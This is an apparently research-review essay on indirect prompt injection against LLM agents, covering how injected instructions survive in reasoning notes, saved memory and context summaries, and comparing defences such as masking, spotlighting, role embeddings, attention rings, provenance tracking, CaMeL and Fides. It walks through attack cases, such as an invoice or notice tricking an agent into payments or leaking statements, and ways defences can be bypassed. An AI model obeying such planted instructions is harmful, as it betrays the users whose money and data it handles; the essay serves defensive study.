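$\beta$ includes the residual effect because the agent's notes remain in the context when the cleaned text is left out. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 8$, the limit is 1.7%. If hostile notes reduced $\beta$ by 3, the limit would rise to 34%. The proof assumes that $\beta$ is positive, so it explains why masking could matter but doesn't show that it does.

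In a banking example from the appendix, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice of a rent increase of 100 and follow its instructions. An attacker has added a claim that the file is only a preview and that a payment will unlock it. The agent accepts this in its reasoning, looks up recent transactions, and plans the payment. It then sends the money even though the software has cleaned the notice. With masking, the agent makes the same lookup but then looks for the scheduled rent payment it needs to change.

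The example fits the idea that notes can keep an attack alive, but it isn't a clean test. The placeholder in the successful run also includes a reminder to focus on the user's request, which might have helped by itself. The paper also prints the attacker's claim in full with the label "Sanitized", so it's unclear what the agent could still read after the cleaning.

### What a gap of 1.46 points means

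Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, using three styles of attack. Without a defence, attack success ranged from 2% to 32% and averaged about 10.6% across the nine combinations of model and attack. With the full defence, it never exceeded 0.62%. When the researchers turned off masking but kept the cleaning, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

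In 1,000 attempts, these averages correspond to about 106 hijacked runs without a defence, 17 or 18 with cleaning alone, and 3 with cleaning and masking. The gap of 1.46 percentage points between the last two is small partly because almost 900 of the attempts would have failed without any defence, and cleaning stops most of the rest. Masking still prevents about five out of six of the hijackings that remain after cleaning.

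The average also includes runs that had no earlier restatement to mask. If an attack requires only one call, an agent may propose it right after reading the page, before any hostile reasoning has entered its history. If, for example, the agent had accepted the instruction in an earlier turn in only 30 of the 106 hijacked runs, and the 15 or so hijackings that masking prevented all came from those 30, masking would have changed the outcome in half of the runs where it could help. Kim and colleagues don't report how many runs had such reasoning, so we can't infer much from the 1.46-point average about the danger once an agent has adopted an attacker's plan.

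Imperfect cleaning could make the same gap overstate the residual effect. If the cleaned page still contains part of the instruction, a note about mustard may work by drawing the model back to what is left. That effect belongs in the top row of the mustard table, where the source is still present. The note might have no effect if the page were completely clean. AgentDojo allows a better test because its attacks are added to ordinary tool results. An experimenter could restore the original result, removing all of the attack, and then compare runs with the notes kept, masked, or replaced by neutral text of the same length.

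Masking might also help by giving the agent a fresh start, which seemed to protect models from self-conditioning on their errors. In that case, removing any long stretch of reasoning could help, even one that never mentioned the attack. A control that masks an equal amount of unrelated reasoning would test this.

Masking didn't reduce average performance on clean tasks, which was 75.1% with it and 74.6% without. The defence as a whole lowered the stronger models' performance, with Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 89% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 93% to 87%. In their July 2026 conference slides, Kim and colleagues list masking as optional.

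On DoomArena, CausalArmor reduced attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%. The attacker in DoomArena is another model, which reads the conversation and rewrites entries in a shop's catalogue. The averages in the masking test match the AgentDojo results alone, so it is unknown how much masking helps against this more flexible attacker.

### When the history no longer matches the world

Deleting the record of an attack can cause new problems if the agent has already acted on the attack. In a November 2026 paper, Pakhomov and colleagues found that rewriting an agent's history to show a correct entry made the agent less successful later when the saved plan still held the wrong entry. They also varied the history and the state of the world separately.

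The experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps backed by a database. An agent was stopped just after its first successful change to the data. The receipt in its history was then set to report either success or failure, and the database was independently set to its state before or after the change. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there. The table shows the share of tasks completed across 1,040 runs on 65 task families.

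| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

A false receipt reduced success in both rows, by 17 points when it reported success but the change was missing, and by 10 points when it reported failure but the change was present. The effect of a success receipt was therefore 27 points more favourable when the change was present (97.5% confidence interval 14 to 42). The researchers repeated the test with six more models, and the difference was clearly positive in six of the eight models tested.

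Some errors were easy to see because they left duplicate rows in the database. In tasks that added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The wording may explain some of this difference, because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever the app normally returned.

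A security tool could create the same kind of mismatch. Suppose the shopping agent has already saved a list with mustard when the tool detects the attack. If the tool removes the page's request, the agent's notes, and the record of the save, the history no longer shows the attack, but the mustard is still on the list. The agent has no reason to remove it and may assume that the user wanted it.

CausalArmor avoids much of this problem because it checks a privileged action before it happens and, at least in its published example, keeps earlier calls in the history. Masking the reasoning removes the agent's motives but doesn't misstate what the agent did. The problem remains if CausalArmor misses one harmful action and catches a later one, because the agent would then see the first action without the reasoning that could show it was a mistake.

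Pakhomov and colleagues studied mistakes and altered receipts, and they caution that their results do not establish a limit on what an attacker could do. Their work still suggests telling the agent what is wrong as an alternative to deletion. In one follow-up test, a note that named the wrong action and gave the correct value raised success by 16.5 points, and a note with only the correct value raised it by 11.7. For the shopping agent, a note of the second kind might be "The list should contain lentils, onions and stock", which would correct the list without repeating the attacker's request. But a security tool would first have to know what the list should contain, and Pakhomov and colleagues point out that deployed systems may not know this.

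### Attacks that arrive late

An agent can appear to become less susceptible to an injection over a task when something else has changed. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed a hostile instruction in the result of one of an agent's first five tool calls. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 60% of the time at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and 0% at the fourth and fifth.

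Most of this drop occurred because the agent finished before reaching the hostile text. The tasks needed only three calls, and at each position from the second on, the agent did not read the injection in 13 to 19 of 20 runs. When the agent did read it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 runs at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second, 2 of 7 at the third and none of 5 at the last two combined. This may be a real decline, but the samples are tiny and the model is old.

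The experiment also varied when the text arrived but did not measure how long its influence lasted. Measuring that would require placing the injection at the same point each time, removing it, and giving the agent a chance to obey it after different numbers of steps.

### Instructions that agents save to memory

Some systems carry text from one session to the next. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) reported in August that planted blocks of reasoning could influence later sessions. They also reported that they could no longer reproduce their attacks after disclosing the problem to the providers. Text more commonly persists through saved memory, which lets an agent remember a user's preferences or earlier work. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes the risk that an agent will save an outside instruction as a rule and apply it after the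 original content is gone.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested this on OpenClaw and Claude Code, two agent programs with persistent memory, running on DeepSeek and Qwen models. The user asked the agent to answer a question using a document that also contained a request to remember a harmful rule, such as inviting an outside account to every new calendar event. In a new session, the user then asked for an ordinary task to which the rule applied.

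On average, Claude Code saved the rule in 67% of attempts and OpenClaw in 74%. In the later session, Claude Code followed the rule 82% of the time and OpenClaw 56%. Claude Code followed the rule at a higher rate than it saved it, so the later test evidently started mostly from memories that already contained the rule.

This is much stronger evidence of a residual effect than the masking test, because the document was gone and the agent was very unlikely to invite the attacker's account by chance. But a saved rule has advantages over a passing note, since the attacker asked the agent to save it and the agent's software presents memory as something to use in later work. In the ChatGPT system prompt that *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reconstructs, retrieved memories appear in a separate system message, so text that entered as an untrusted document could return under the most trusted role tag.

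Huang and colleagues also varied the voice of the request. The first-person version of the document read as if the user were speaking, with phrases such as "please help me". Claude Code saved the rule 83% of the time with the first-person version, 54% with a second-person version and 48% with an impersonal one. OpenClaw saved it 65% to 67% of the time with all three. The Claude Code result varied widely across settings, but it fits role confusion, in which the model mistakes the document's text for the user's. The experiment doesn't test whether a sentence gains authority by sounding like the model's own reasoning, since none of the versions used that voice. It also measures only whether the agent saved the rule, so the effect of the saved wording on later sessions is unknown.

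The researchers then had the agents work with up to five harmless documents after saving the rule and before the test. They saw no consistent decline in attack success, but after five documents it was lower in all eight combinations of agent and task, and the average had fallen from 80% to 67%. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. With OpenClaw, the success rate fell from 37% to 10% for copying emails to the attacker, but only from 90% to 87% for calendar invitations.

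Warnings worked better before the agent saved the rule to memory than after. Huang and colleagues placed a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without confirmation. In the calendar task, this reduced saving from images and PDFs to between 0% and 7%, but saving from plain text remained at 84% for Claude Code and 67% for OpenClaw. A matching reminder in the later session told the agent to get confirmation before disclosing information because of a stored rule, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time for both agents.

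*Bad Memory* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused to carry out a malicious instruction but left it in their memory files, where a later session or a weaker model could find it. Some agents responded to attacks by removing the hostile text from these files or adding security rules, while others moved risky instructions to more trusted locations.

### Copies that the agent makes later

Once an instruction is in memory, an agent can also create new copies by acting on it and recording what it did. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced this through five memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. They joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences, ran each task as a new session with an empty context, and added one hostile passage to a tool result in the first session. For each later task, the memory system retrieved apparently relevant material and placed it before the user's request.

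The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna with unoptimised attacks. The last column covers only later tasks where hostile content was retrieved, and gives the share in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Hostile content stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% |
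| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% |

In the first session, when the agent read the original text, it obeyed in 21% to 25% of runs. So for four of the five systems, the remembered version worked about as well as the original, although the tasks differed. Most of the difference between systems came from how often they retrieved the hostile content. Graphiti sometimes kept an exact copy of that content but returned short facts that left it out.

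Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the system retrieves an entry from the first session, from propagation, in which it retrieves a hostile entry created or rewritten later. They kept retrieved memories out of each new session's record, so the system couldn't copy them directly back into memory. New copies had to come through other routes, such as the agent's messages and actions, which makes propagation the closest thing to a restatement in these memory experiments.

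Of the retrievals that returned hostile content, 18% to 40% included a later copy, usually along with the original entry. After the researchers had another model refine the attacks for each memory system, these shares rose to between 37% and 63%. Agents also obeyed retrieved content more often, and Letta's rate rose from 24% to 64%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies may make an instruction look like an established requirement.

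That explanation fits the copying view, but the selection problem with reasoning traces appears here too. An agent that obeys an instruction is more likely to record having done so, so copies would be more common after compliance even if they had no effect on it. The refined attacks were also more persuasive, which could have increased both copying and compliance. An experimenter could separate these effects by freezing a memory that holds the original and a later copy, then running the next task with both, only the original, only the copy, or neither.

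An attack's influence can also fade as newer memories accumulate. In sequences of up to 60 tasks from several domains, four of the systems obeyed the attack less often the further they got from it, while Letta still obeyed about 15% of the time after more than 30 sessions. But when the researchers filled the memory with around 50 harmless conversations before the attack, Letta never obeyed in a later task, although it had stored the hostile content in 96% of runs. Under the same conditions, Memora's agents obeyed in only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences included at least one such task.

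## Defences that mark the source inside the model's text and representations

Once an agent has copied hostile text into its notes and memory, deleting every copy is difficult. Developers can instead leave the text in place and label it as untrusted. Labelling the source span is easy, because the software that fetched the page can record where it came from. But when the model restates the page's instruction as "I need to add mustard", it produces new text. The page's label doesn't automatically carry over to that text, and it can limit the restatement's influence only if it does.

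### Marks around and between the words

The simplest label is a delimiter, a marker placed before and after the untrusted text. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why delimiters are weak. Only a few tokens mark the source, so their effect is likely to fade in a long document, and attackers who learn the markers can use them in their own text. Stripping markers out of the input isn't a reliable defence either, because in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, fake reasoning sometimes worked without any tags.

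In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting. In one form of it, the software puts a special character between all the words of the untrusted text, and the prompt explains what the character means. The marking continues through the whole text, so every part of it looks different from the user's request.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, compared spotlighting with other defences. The models answered questions about passages that contained injected phishing, advertising or propaganda instructions. With Llama 3 8B, spotlighting reduced the success rate of a plain injection from 54% to 31%, but only from 85% to 83% when the injection made it look as if the user's question had already been answered. With GPT-4.1, the success rate of this second attack fell further, from 63% to 27%. Chen and colleagues describe spotlighting as special tokens around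 the data, so these figures may not apply to the version that marks every word.

Suppose the software puts delimiters around the recipe page, a caret between its words, and the tag L7 in front of the line about mustard. The table shows which of these marks remain in three possible restatements.

| Restatement | Delimiters | Carets | Line tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: "include^a^jar^of^mustard" | Absent | Present | Present only if the model copies it |
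| Paraphrase: "I need to add mustard" | Absent | Absent | Present only if the model cites it |
| Summary: "Buy lentils, onions, stock, mustard" | Absent | Absent | Present only if the model cites a line for each item |

The carets can survive only in an exact copy of the page's text, and even then the model may remove them. Software could trace an exact copy to the page without the carets by comparing the words. The carets disappear when the model adopts the text as its own plan, which is where the theory of role confusion predicts the most danger.

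### Making the model cite its instruction

Chen and colleagues propose a method that tags lines and relies on the model to cite the tags. They noticed that models sometimes wrote a phrase such as "For the second instruction" just before obeying an attacker. If a model can identify the instruction it is carrying out, software can check whether that instruction came from the user.

The software splits the outside text into short lines and gives each one a tag. The user's instruction always gets the first tag. For each instruction it carries out, the model has to write the tag, the instruction and the response. The software then deletes every response that doesn't have the user's tag. Chen and colleagues added the tags because a model may reword or summarise an instruction, which makes it hard to match with the original, but the tag can stay the same.

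On three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, injections into the passages succeeded at most 7% of the time, compared with up to 97% on the same models without a defence. On three GPT models, the rate stayed below 2%. Two attacks that used a model's gradients to search for effective text succeeded 4% to 9% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same or improved, but accuracy in judging a text's sentiment fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Without two worked examples in the prompt, some models formatted their answers badly and the filter discarded correct responses.

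The tag is still only the model's own statement about what it is doing. Chen and colleagues assume that attackers don't know how the defence works, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew the user's tag could tell the model to begin its response with it. To address this, they suggest picking a random tag for each conversation. This stops attackers from guessing the tag, but the model can still see it, so an attacker might get the model to use the tag without learning what it is. A test of random tags would need to include that attack.

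The method also works best when the attacker wants a separate response, such as a link to a phishing site. If the attacker instead wants mustard added to the user's shopping list, the mustard would appear inside the response to the user's own request. The model could correctly cite the user's tag for the list, and the filter would keep the whole list.

### Training models to mark suspect reasoning

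A model can also learn to write labels into its reasoning trace. *Thought Purity* (Xue, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this as a defence against an attack hidden in a prompt's worked examples. Some of the examples contain an odd string of characters followed by an unnecessary step that makes the answer wrong. When the same string appears in a new question, the attacked model tends to add the step too. For example, when asked for five plus two, it gets seven, adds another two and answers nine.

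In the training examples, the reasoning trace opens with a warning label, a pair of harm labels surrounds the malicious step, and the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct answers and for using the labels properly. The harm labels surround the restated material, whereas a delimiter surrounds only the source.

The improvements were mostly small. Across two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models and four sets of questions, the share of answers that matched the attacker's intention fell by 1 to 8 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, it fell from 55% to 52%. When there was no attack, the training lowered accuracy by at most 2 points and raised it by up to 5.

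Xue and colleagues report that the model rarely gave the ideal response, which is to give a warning and leave out the malicious step. In some responses, it wrote the warning and still reached the attacker's answer. The tests used a single known string in the prompt's examples and no tool output, so a model could learn to recognise that string without learning anything about where a step came from.

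*ReasAlign* also teaches models to identify injections in their reasoning. The model that writes its training examples is told explicitly which content is the injection. Both methods therefore teach a model to label content that looks hostile, whereas a source label would have to cover everything from the page, including the harmless lines. No published method seems to make a model mark every quotation of outside text in its reasoning and test whether the marks last until the model acts.

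### When a summary removes the label

An agent that works for a long time eventually fills its context and has to summarise it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines this step in popular open-source coding agents. Before summarising, some of these agents flatten the conversation into one string, with ordinary words marking each speaker. They don't neutralise the same words when they appear inside untrusted content, so a line in a file can look like a message from the user.

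Four of the programs keep each message's role separate from its text and don't have this weakness. *Compaction Laundering* concludes that the software causes the failure by erasing the source before the model can see it. Losing track of sources is therefore not always a limitation of the model. But separate roles protect only the material that goes into the summary. If the model then writes "add mustard" in the summary, the source is lost again.

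Software can prompt the model to name its sources as it writes. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested a system that ranks inputs by how trusted their source is. With an unmodified 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the system raised the rate at which answers attributed a fact to its less trusted source from 0% to 92%. It withstood 94% of injections in a held-out test, up from 27%, and 87% when attackers adapted to it. Answer quality fell by about 4%. A source label can evidently carry over to the model's new wording if the system is designed to preserve it, although attributing a fact in an answer is easier than attributing every step of a long trace.

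*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) compares a monitor's decisions with and without the wording that marks a claim as unverified, while keeping the claim and the proposed action fixed. An experimenter could use the same method to measure the effect of a missing attribution by removing only "the page says" from the mustard note.

### Labels in the representations

A label can also be part of a token's embedding, the list of numbers that a language model makes from the token and then transforms layer by layer. In an ordinary model, the word "add" has the same embedding on a web page as in a user's request. Several methods change the embedding according to the token's role, so every word of a long page carries the label and an attacker can't type a different one.

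Wu and colleagues add a learned vector for the role:

$$x_m = e^{\text{token}}_m + e^{\text{role}}_{h_m}$$

Here $x_m$ is the input for token $m$, and $h_m$ is one of four roles: system, user, data or output. In the paper's tests, this method improved average resistance to instructions hidden in data by up to 15.75%, with no loss of general ability.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. The rotation turns each pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(-x_2, x_1)$, so it adds no parameters. They trained six open models on ordinary instructions, with no attack examples. Compared with the same models using delimiters and an explanatory prompt, the rotation reduced average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% on code. Usefulness stayed about the same on most models. In this comparison, the learned vector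 from Wu and colleagues gave little or no average improvement.

The vector may have worked less well because its signal faded in later layers. Zverev and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With the vector, the classifiers had perfect accuracy at the first layer, but in later layers they were about as accurate as on the model with delimiters. With the rotation, they remained more accurate throughout.

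Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, avoid this fading by adding a role vector again at every layer. This takes only about 0.4 million extra parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Gradient-based attacks succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than when labels were added only at the input, and the model's usefulness hardly changed.

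### What label the model's own words receive

All these labels stay with the page's words for as long as the words are in the context. When the model restates those words, it generates new tokens, which the software also has to label. The software has a record of which tokens the model generated, but not of which of those tokens repeat the page.

Wu and colleagues' system labels untrusted text as "data" but labels the model's restatement of it as "output". They included the output label partly because a model's replies can contain instructions that matter later in a conversation, such as a request for more details. ASIDE has only two labels, instructions and data, and neither suits a reasoning trace. If the model's notes count as data, the model learns not to carry out its own plans, but if they count as instructions, a copied command also counts as one to carry out.

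An experiment by Zverev and colleagues suggests that the label could matter. They left an injected instruction inside the data but gave its tokens the embeddings of instruction tokens, and the model followed it almost twice as often. Labelling a restatement as an instruction would make a similar change, although the restatement would also differ from the original text in wording and position.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, rank four sources in what they call rings. The operator has Ring 0, the model's own text Ring 1, the user Ring 2 and untrusted content Ring 3. Restating a line from a web page therefore moves its content from the bottom ring to one above the user. Kariyappa and Suh make the opposite choice:

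| Method | Label on the page's line | Label on the restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Data | Output |
| Kariyappa and Suh | Middle of three ranks | Lowest rank |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lowest of four ranks | Second-highest rank |

The low rank looks safer, but it may do little in practice. Kariyappa and Suh trained their models on conflicts between different parts of the input, so the models apparently saw no examples of a hostile instruction in their own output. More fundamentally, any fixed label treats "I need to save the list" and "I need to add mustard" alike despite their different origins, because it records only who wrote them, and the model wrote both. Even a correct label helps only if it influences the model more than the text's style does. Role probes like those of Ye and colleagues could test this.

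### Blocking the model's view of the page

The system built by Zhang and colleagues relies mainly on attention, the operation by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. The model computes a score for each earlier token, and a higher score gives that token more weight. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends on the two tokens' rings:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

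The first part is the ordinary attention score, computed from a vector $q_i$ for the token that is attending and a vector $k_j$ for the token it attends to, both of length $d_k$. The second part, $B$, is initialized to a large negative number when a token from the model or the user attends to untrusted text, and to zero otherwise.

The penalty that protects the model from the page doesn't apply to a copy of the page's content in the model's own text. If the page's line about mustard and a note repeating it have the same score before the penalty, and the penalty is 5, the note gets $e^5$, or about 148, times as much weight as the page's line.

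The block also makes such a copy unlikely, because the model can hardly read what it would have to copy. With Llama 3 8B, attack success on three unfamiliar test sets fell from 17–24% to 0.03% or less. When Zhang and colleagues set $B$ to zero in the trained model, success rose to 68–90%. Two attacks optimised with full access to the model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% on the undefended model. Those attacks could change the injected words but not their ring. Neither was designed specifically to make the model restate the text, which would have given its content a new ring.

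The labels in these experiments were also unusually precise. In the training data and the matching test set, only the injected sentence had the Ring 3 label, while the surrounding document had the user's ring. In practice, software that fetches a recipe can't identify which sentence is hostile, so it would have to put the whole page in Ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system suppresses useful content in that ring along with attacks, so the shopping agent would resist the injection but have trouble reading the recipe's real ingredients.

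Their test of general usefulness doesn't measure this drawback because it consisted of open-ended requests. A judge preferred the protected models' answers to the original models' 43% to 61% of the time, where 50% means equal quality. A developer could weaken the penalty to let the agent read the page, but the agent could then restate the page's content, and the restatement would be in Ring 1.

### Estimating the source of each generated token

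A better label would follow the content into the model's own words, but software outside the model can't easily supply one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a monitor limited to a tool's inputs and outputs can't observe how untrusted text turned into a trusted-looking argument during hidden reasoning. *Isotope*, an open-source project on GitHub, estimates this from inside the model. Its results come from the developer's own tests on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

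Each token starts with a distribution $U$ that assigns it entirely to its source, such as the user or a particular document. The software updates this distribution at every layer:

$$U'_t = U_t + \alpha_t \Big(\sum_j w_{tj}\,U_j - U_t\Big)$$

Here $U_t$ is token $t$'s distribution before the layer, and $U'_t$ is its distribution afterwards. $\alpha_t$ is the share of the token's new state that comes from attention, and $w_{tj}$ is the weight that attention puts on token $j$. Suppose a token starts out attributed entirely to the user, attention supplies 20% of its new state, and half of that comes from a web page. After one layer, the page's share is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

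Each token the model generates starts with the final distribution of the position that produced it. A paraphrase such as "I need to add mustard" can therefore be attributed partly to the page even if it shares few words with it. Of the methods here, only this one is designed to pass an origin label to a restatement without asking the model to write the label.

The system prompt dominates these distributions, at around 95%, so *Isotope* compares only the untrusted share with the user's:

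$$u = \frac{\text{untrusted share}}{\text{untrusted share} + \text{user's share}}$$

In one published record, a proposed bank transfer had a 4.1% share from an invoice and a 2.9% share from the user. The resulting score of 0.59 was above the limit of 0.35, so the software blocked the transfer.

In harmless tasks where the user asked the agent to email a document's contents, the email body scored 0.55 to 0.60. The decision to send it scored only 0.07, and the recipient's address scored as low as 0.005. Decisions driven by an attacker scored 0.54 to 0.62, about the same as the harmless email bodies, so a single limit for all text would block legitimate quotations. *Isotope* therefore checks the choice of tool and sensitive details such as the recipient or the amount, but lets the content through.

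The benchmark has 16 attacks and 10 harmless tasks. *Isotope* reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 44% to zero. The agent completed 90% of the harmless tasks with *Isotope* and all of them without a defence. A yes-or-no label, which marks a token as untrusted after any contact with untrusted text, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 20% of the harmless tasks. When an attack was present, the agent completed the user's task 50% of the time with *Isotope* and 56% without it.

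These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. It included the seven tasks that the developer used to choose the limits, and the attacks were handwritten, with no attacker searching for text that lowers the score. The agent also made its tool calls without long reasoning traces. Each generated token inherits a mixture of sources, so thousands of reasoning tokens might blur the difference between the user's influence and the page's. Attention is also only an approximate guide to influence. The tracking adds about 8% to the model's computing time, and it can't use the fast attention software that large systems normally rely on.

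Even with perfect estimates, the mustard would stay on the list. The decision to save the list comes from the user, so it should get a low score. The lentils and the mustard both come from the page, and *Isotope* allows content from the page because the user asked for it. The software could stop the page from making the agent email the list to a stranger, but it has no basis for treating one item differently from another.

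## Defences that track the source outside the model

Software outside the model can also keep a record of where text came from. Defences of this kind are designed on the assumption that the model itself will lose track. The software can't trace how a web page influenced the model's reasoning, but it can record exactly which text it put in the model's context, and a model can't restate text it never received. Security engineers call this approach information-flow control. They label data by source, carry the labels over to everything derived from it (taint tracking), and check them before the system does anything consequential.

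Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a plumber who is already a saved payee. The invoice gives the amount, 240, and contains an instruction to email the latest bank statement to an address in the footer. An ordinary agent writes, "The amount is 240. I also need to email the statement to the accounts address." Both sentences restate the invoice but sound like the agent's own notes. The agent needs the amount to make the payment, so the software can't discard everything that came from the invoice.

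### CaMeL: a plan written before the reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, never shows the invoice to the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python. Here the plan would be to read the file, extract the amount and pay the saved payee. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

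When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model reads the invoice and returns a value in a set format, such as a number. The interpreter stores the value in a variable, along with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and the arguments' records, then allows or denies the call.

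All reasoning about the invoice therefore takes place in the quarantined model. That model may restate the request for the bank statement and even accept it, but it can't send email, and its notes don't go back to the planner. The plan has no step for emailing a statement, so the agent never sends one.

The attacker can still change the amount. One sample rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if untrusted data influenced either the recipient or the amount. That rule would block the payment the user asked for, because the amount came from the invoice. A looser rule could require a trusted recipient but allow the amount to come from the invoice. The agent could then pay the plumber, but it would also pay 2,400 if someone had changed the invoice to that amount.

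*CaMeLoT* is a 2026 extension that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It ranks data from most to least trusted: fixed values in the plan, the user's input, output from untrusted tools, and output from the quarantined model. A value derived from several sources takes the rank of the least trusted one. A restatement by the quarantined model therefore ranks below the page it restates, whereas the rings of Zhang and colleagues would place it above the user. If a plan breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the problem and can try again. The check can reject safe plans because it allows for every number of times a loop could repeat.

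CaMeL's main restriction is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return. If a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email, nobody can write the full plan before reading the email.

### Fides: labels checked at each tool call

Fides, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner read untrusted text at the cost of some of its permissions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, $T$ for trusted or $U$ for untrusted. Combining the two gives $T \sqcup U = U$. Whatever the model writes gets the combined label of all $n$ messages in its context:

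$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

Once the model has read one untrusted message, the software labels everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, whether it copies the message, reports it, adopts it as a plan or is unrelated to it. The software therefore doesn't need to recognise a restatement to label it.

Fides is designed to keep untrusted text out of the planner's context for as long as possible. When a tool returns such text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening the variable puts the text into the context and lowers the context's label from then on.

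The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable too, so the planner can pay the amount without seeing it. Fides can also limit an answer to a type such as yes or no. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit, too little to deliver an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act after reading it.

The table applies both designs to the invoice.

| Proposed call | CaMeL | Fides, invoice hidden | Fides, invoice opened |
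|---|---|---|---|
| Check the account balance | Allowed if planned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay the plumber the invoiced amount | Depends on the rule for amounts | Depends on the rule for amounts | Needs approval |
| Email the statement to the footer address | Not in the plan | Planner hasn't read the request | Needs approval |

Once the planner has opened the invoice, the software has no basis for treating the legitimate payment differently from the attacker's email. It can stop both or ask the user about both.

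### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent without label checks. A second agent, which hid text in variables, reduced this to 21 even with the checks off. The remaining attacks worked because the planner could still open a variable and continue. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

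| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Fides, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Some of the loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled the variables, and a better model had fewer of them. With the reasoning model o1 and the checks off, Fides came within about 6 percentage points of the basic agent.

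The perfect security result also depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A developer has to choose labels without knowing where an attack will come from. A cautious developer would mark more fields as untrusted, and the system would complete fewer tasks.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, citing the work on both Fides and CaMeL. They consider the usual comparison unfair because real agents without these defences often ask a person to approve consequential actions. They argue that a fair test should count the tasks each agent completes without asking. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24% of tasks without needing to ask. Adding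 labels raised this to 36%, and Fides reached 50%.

Their successor to Fides, Prudentia, reached 59%. Its planner has access to the labels and policies, and must justify opening a variable. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19 versus 37) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73% versus 76%).

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a text, which relabels it as trusted. For an email with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But a user who glances at the invoice, sees the right plumber and a plausible amount, and endorses it also endorses the line about the bank statement. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work and warn that people who see too many of them stop reading carefully.

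An attacker can't remove a label by persuading the model, which should help these defences against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a small test in which attacks on one defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to it and 2.6% afterwards. The paper leaves the same test of CaMeL to future work. It also cites AgentDyn, a benchmark in which several such defences blocked too much during realistic tasks.

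### The dilemma of labelling thoughts

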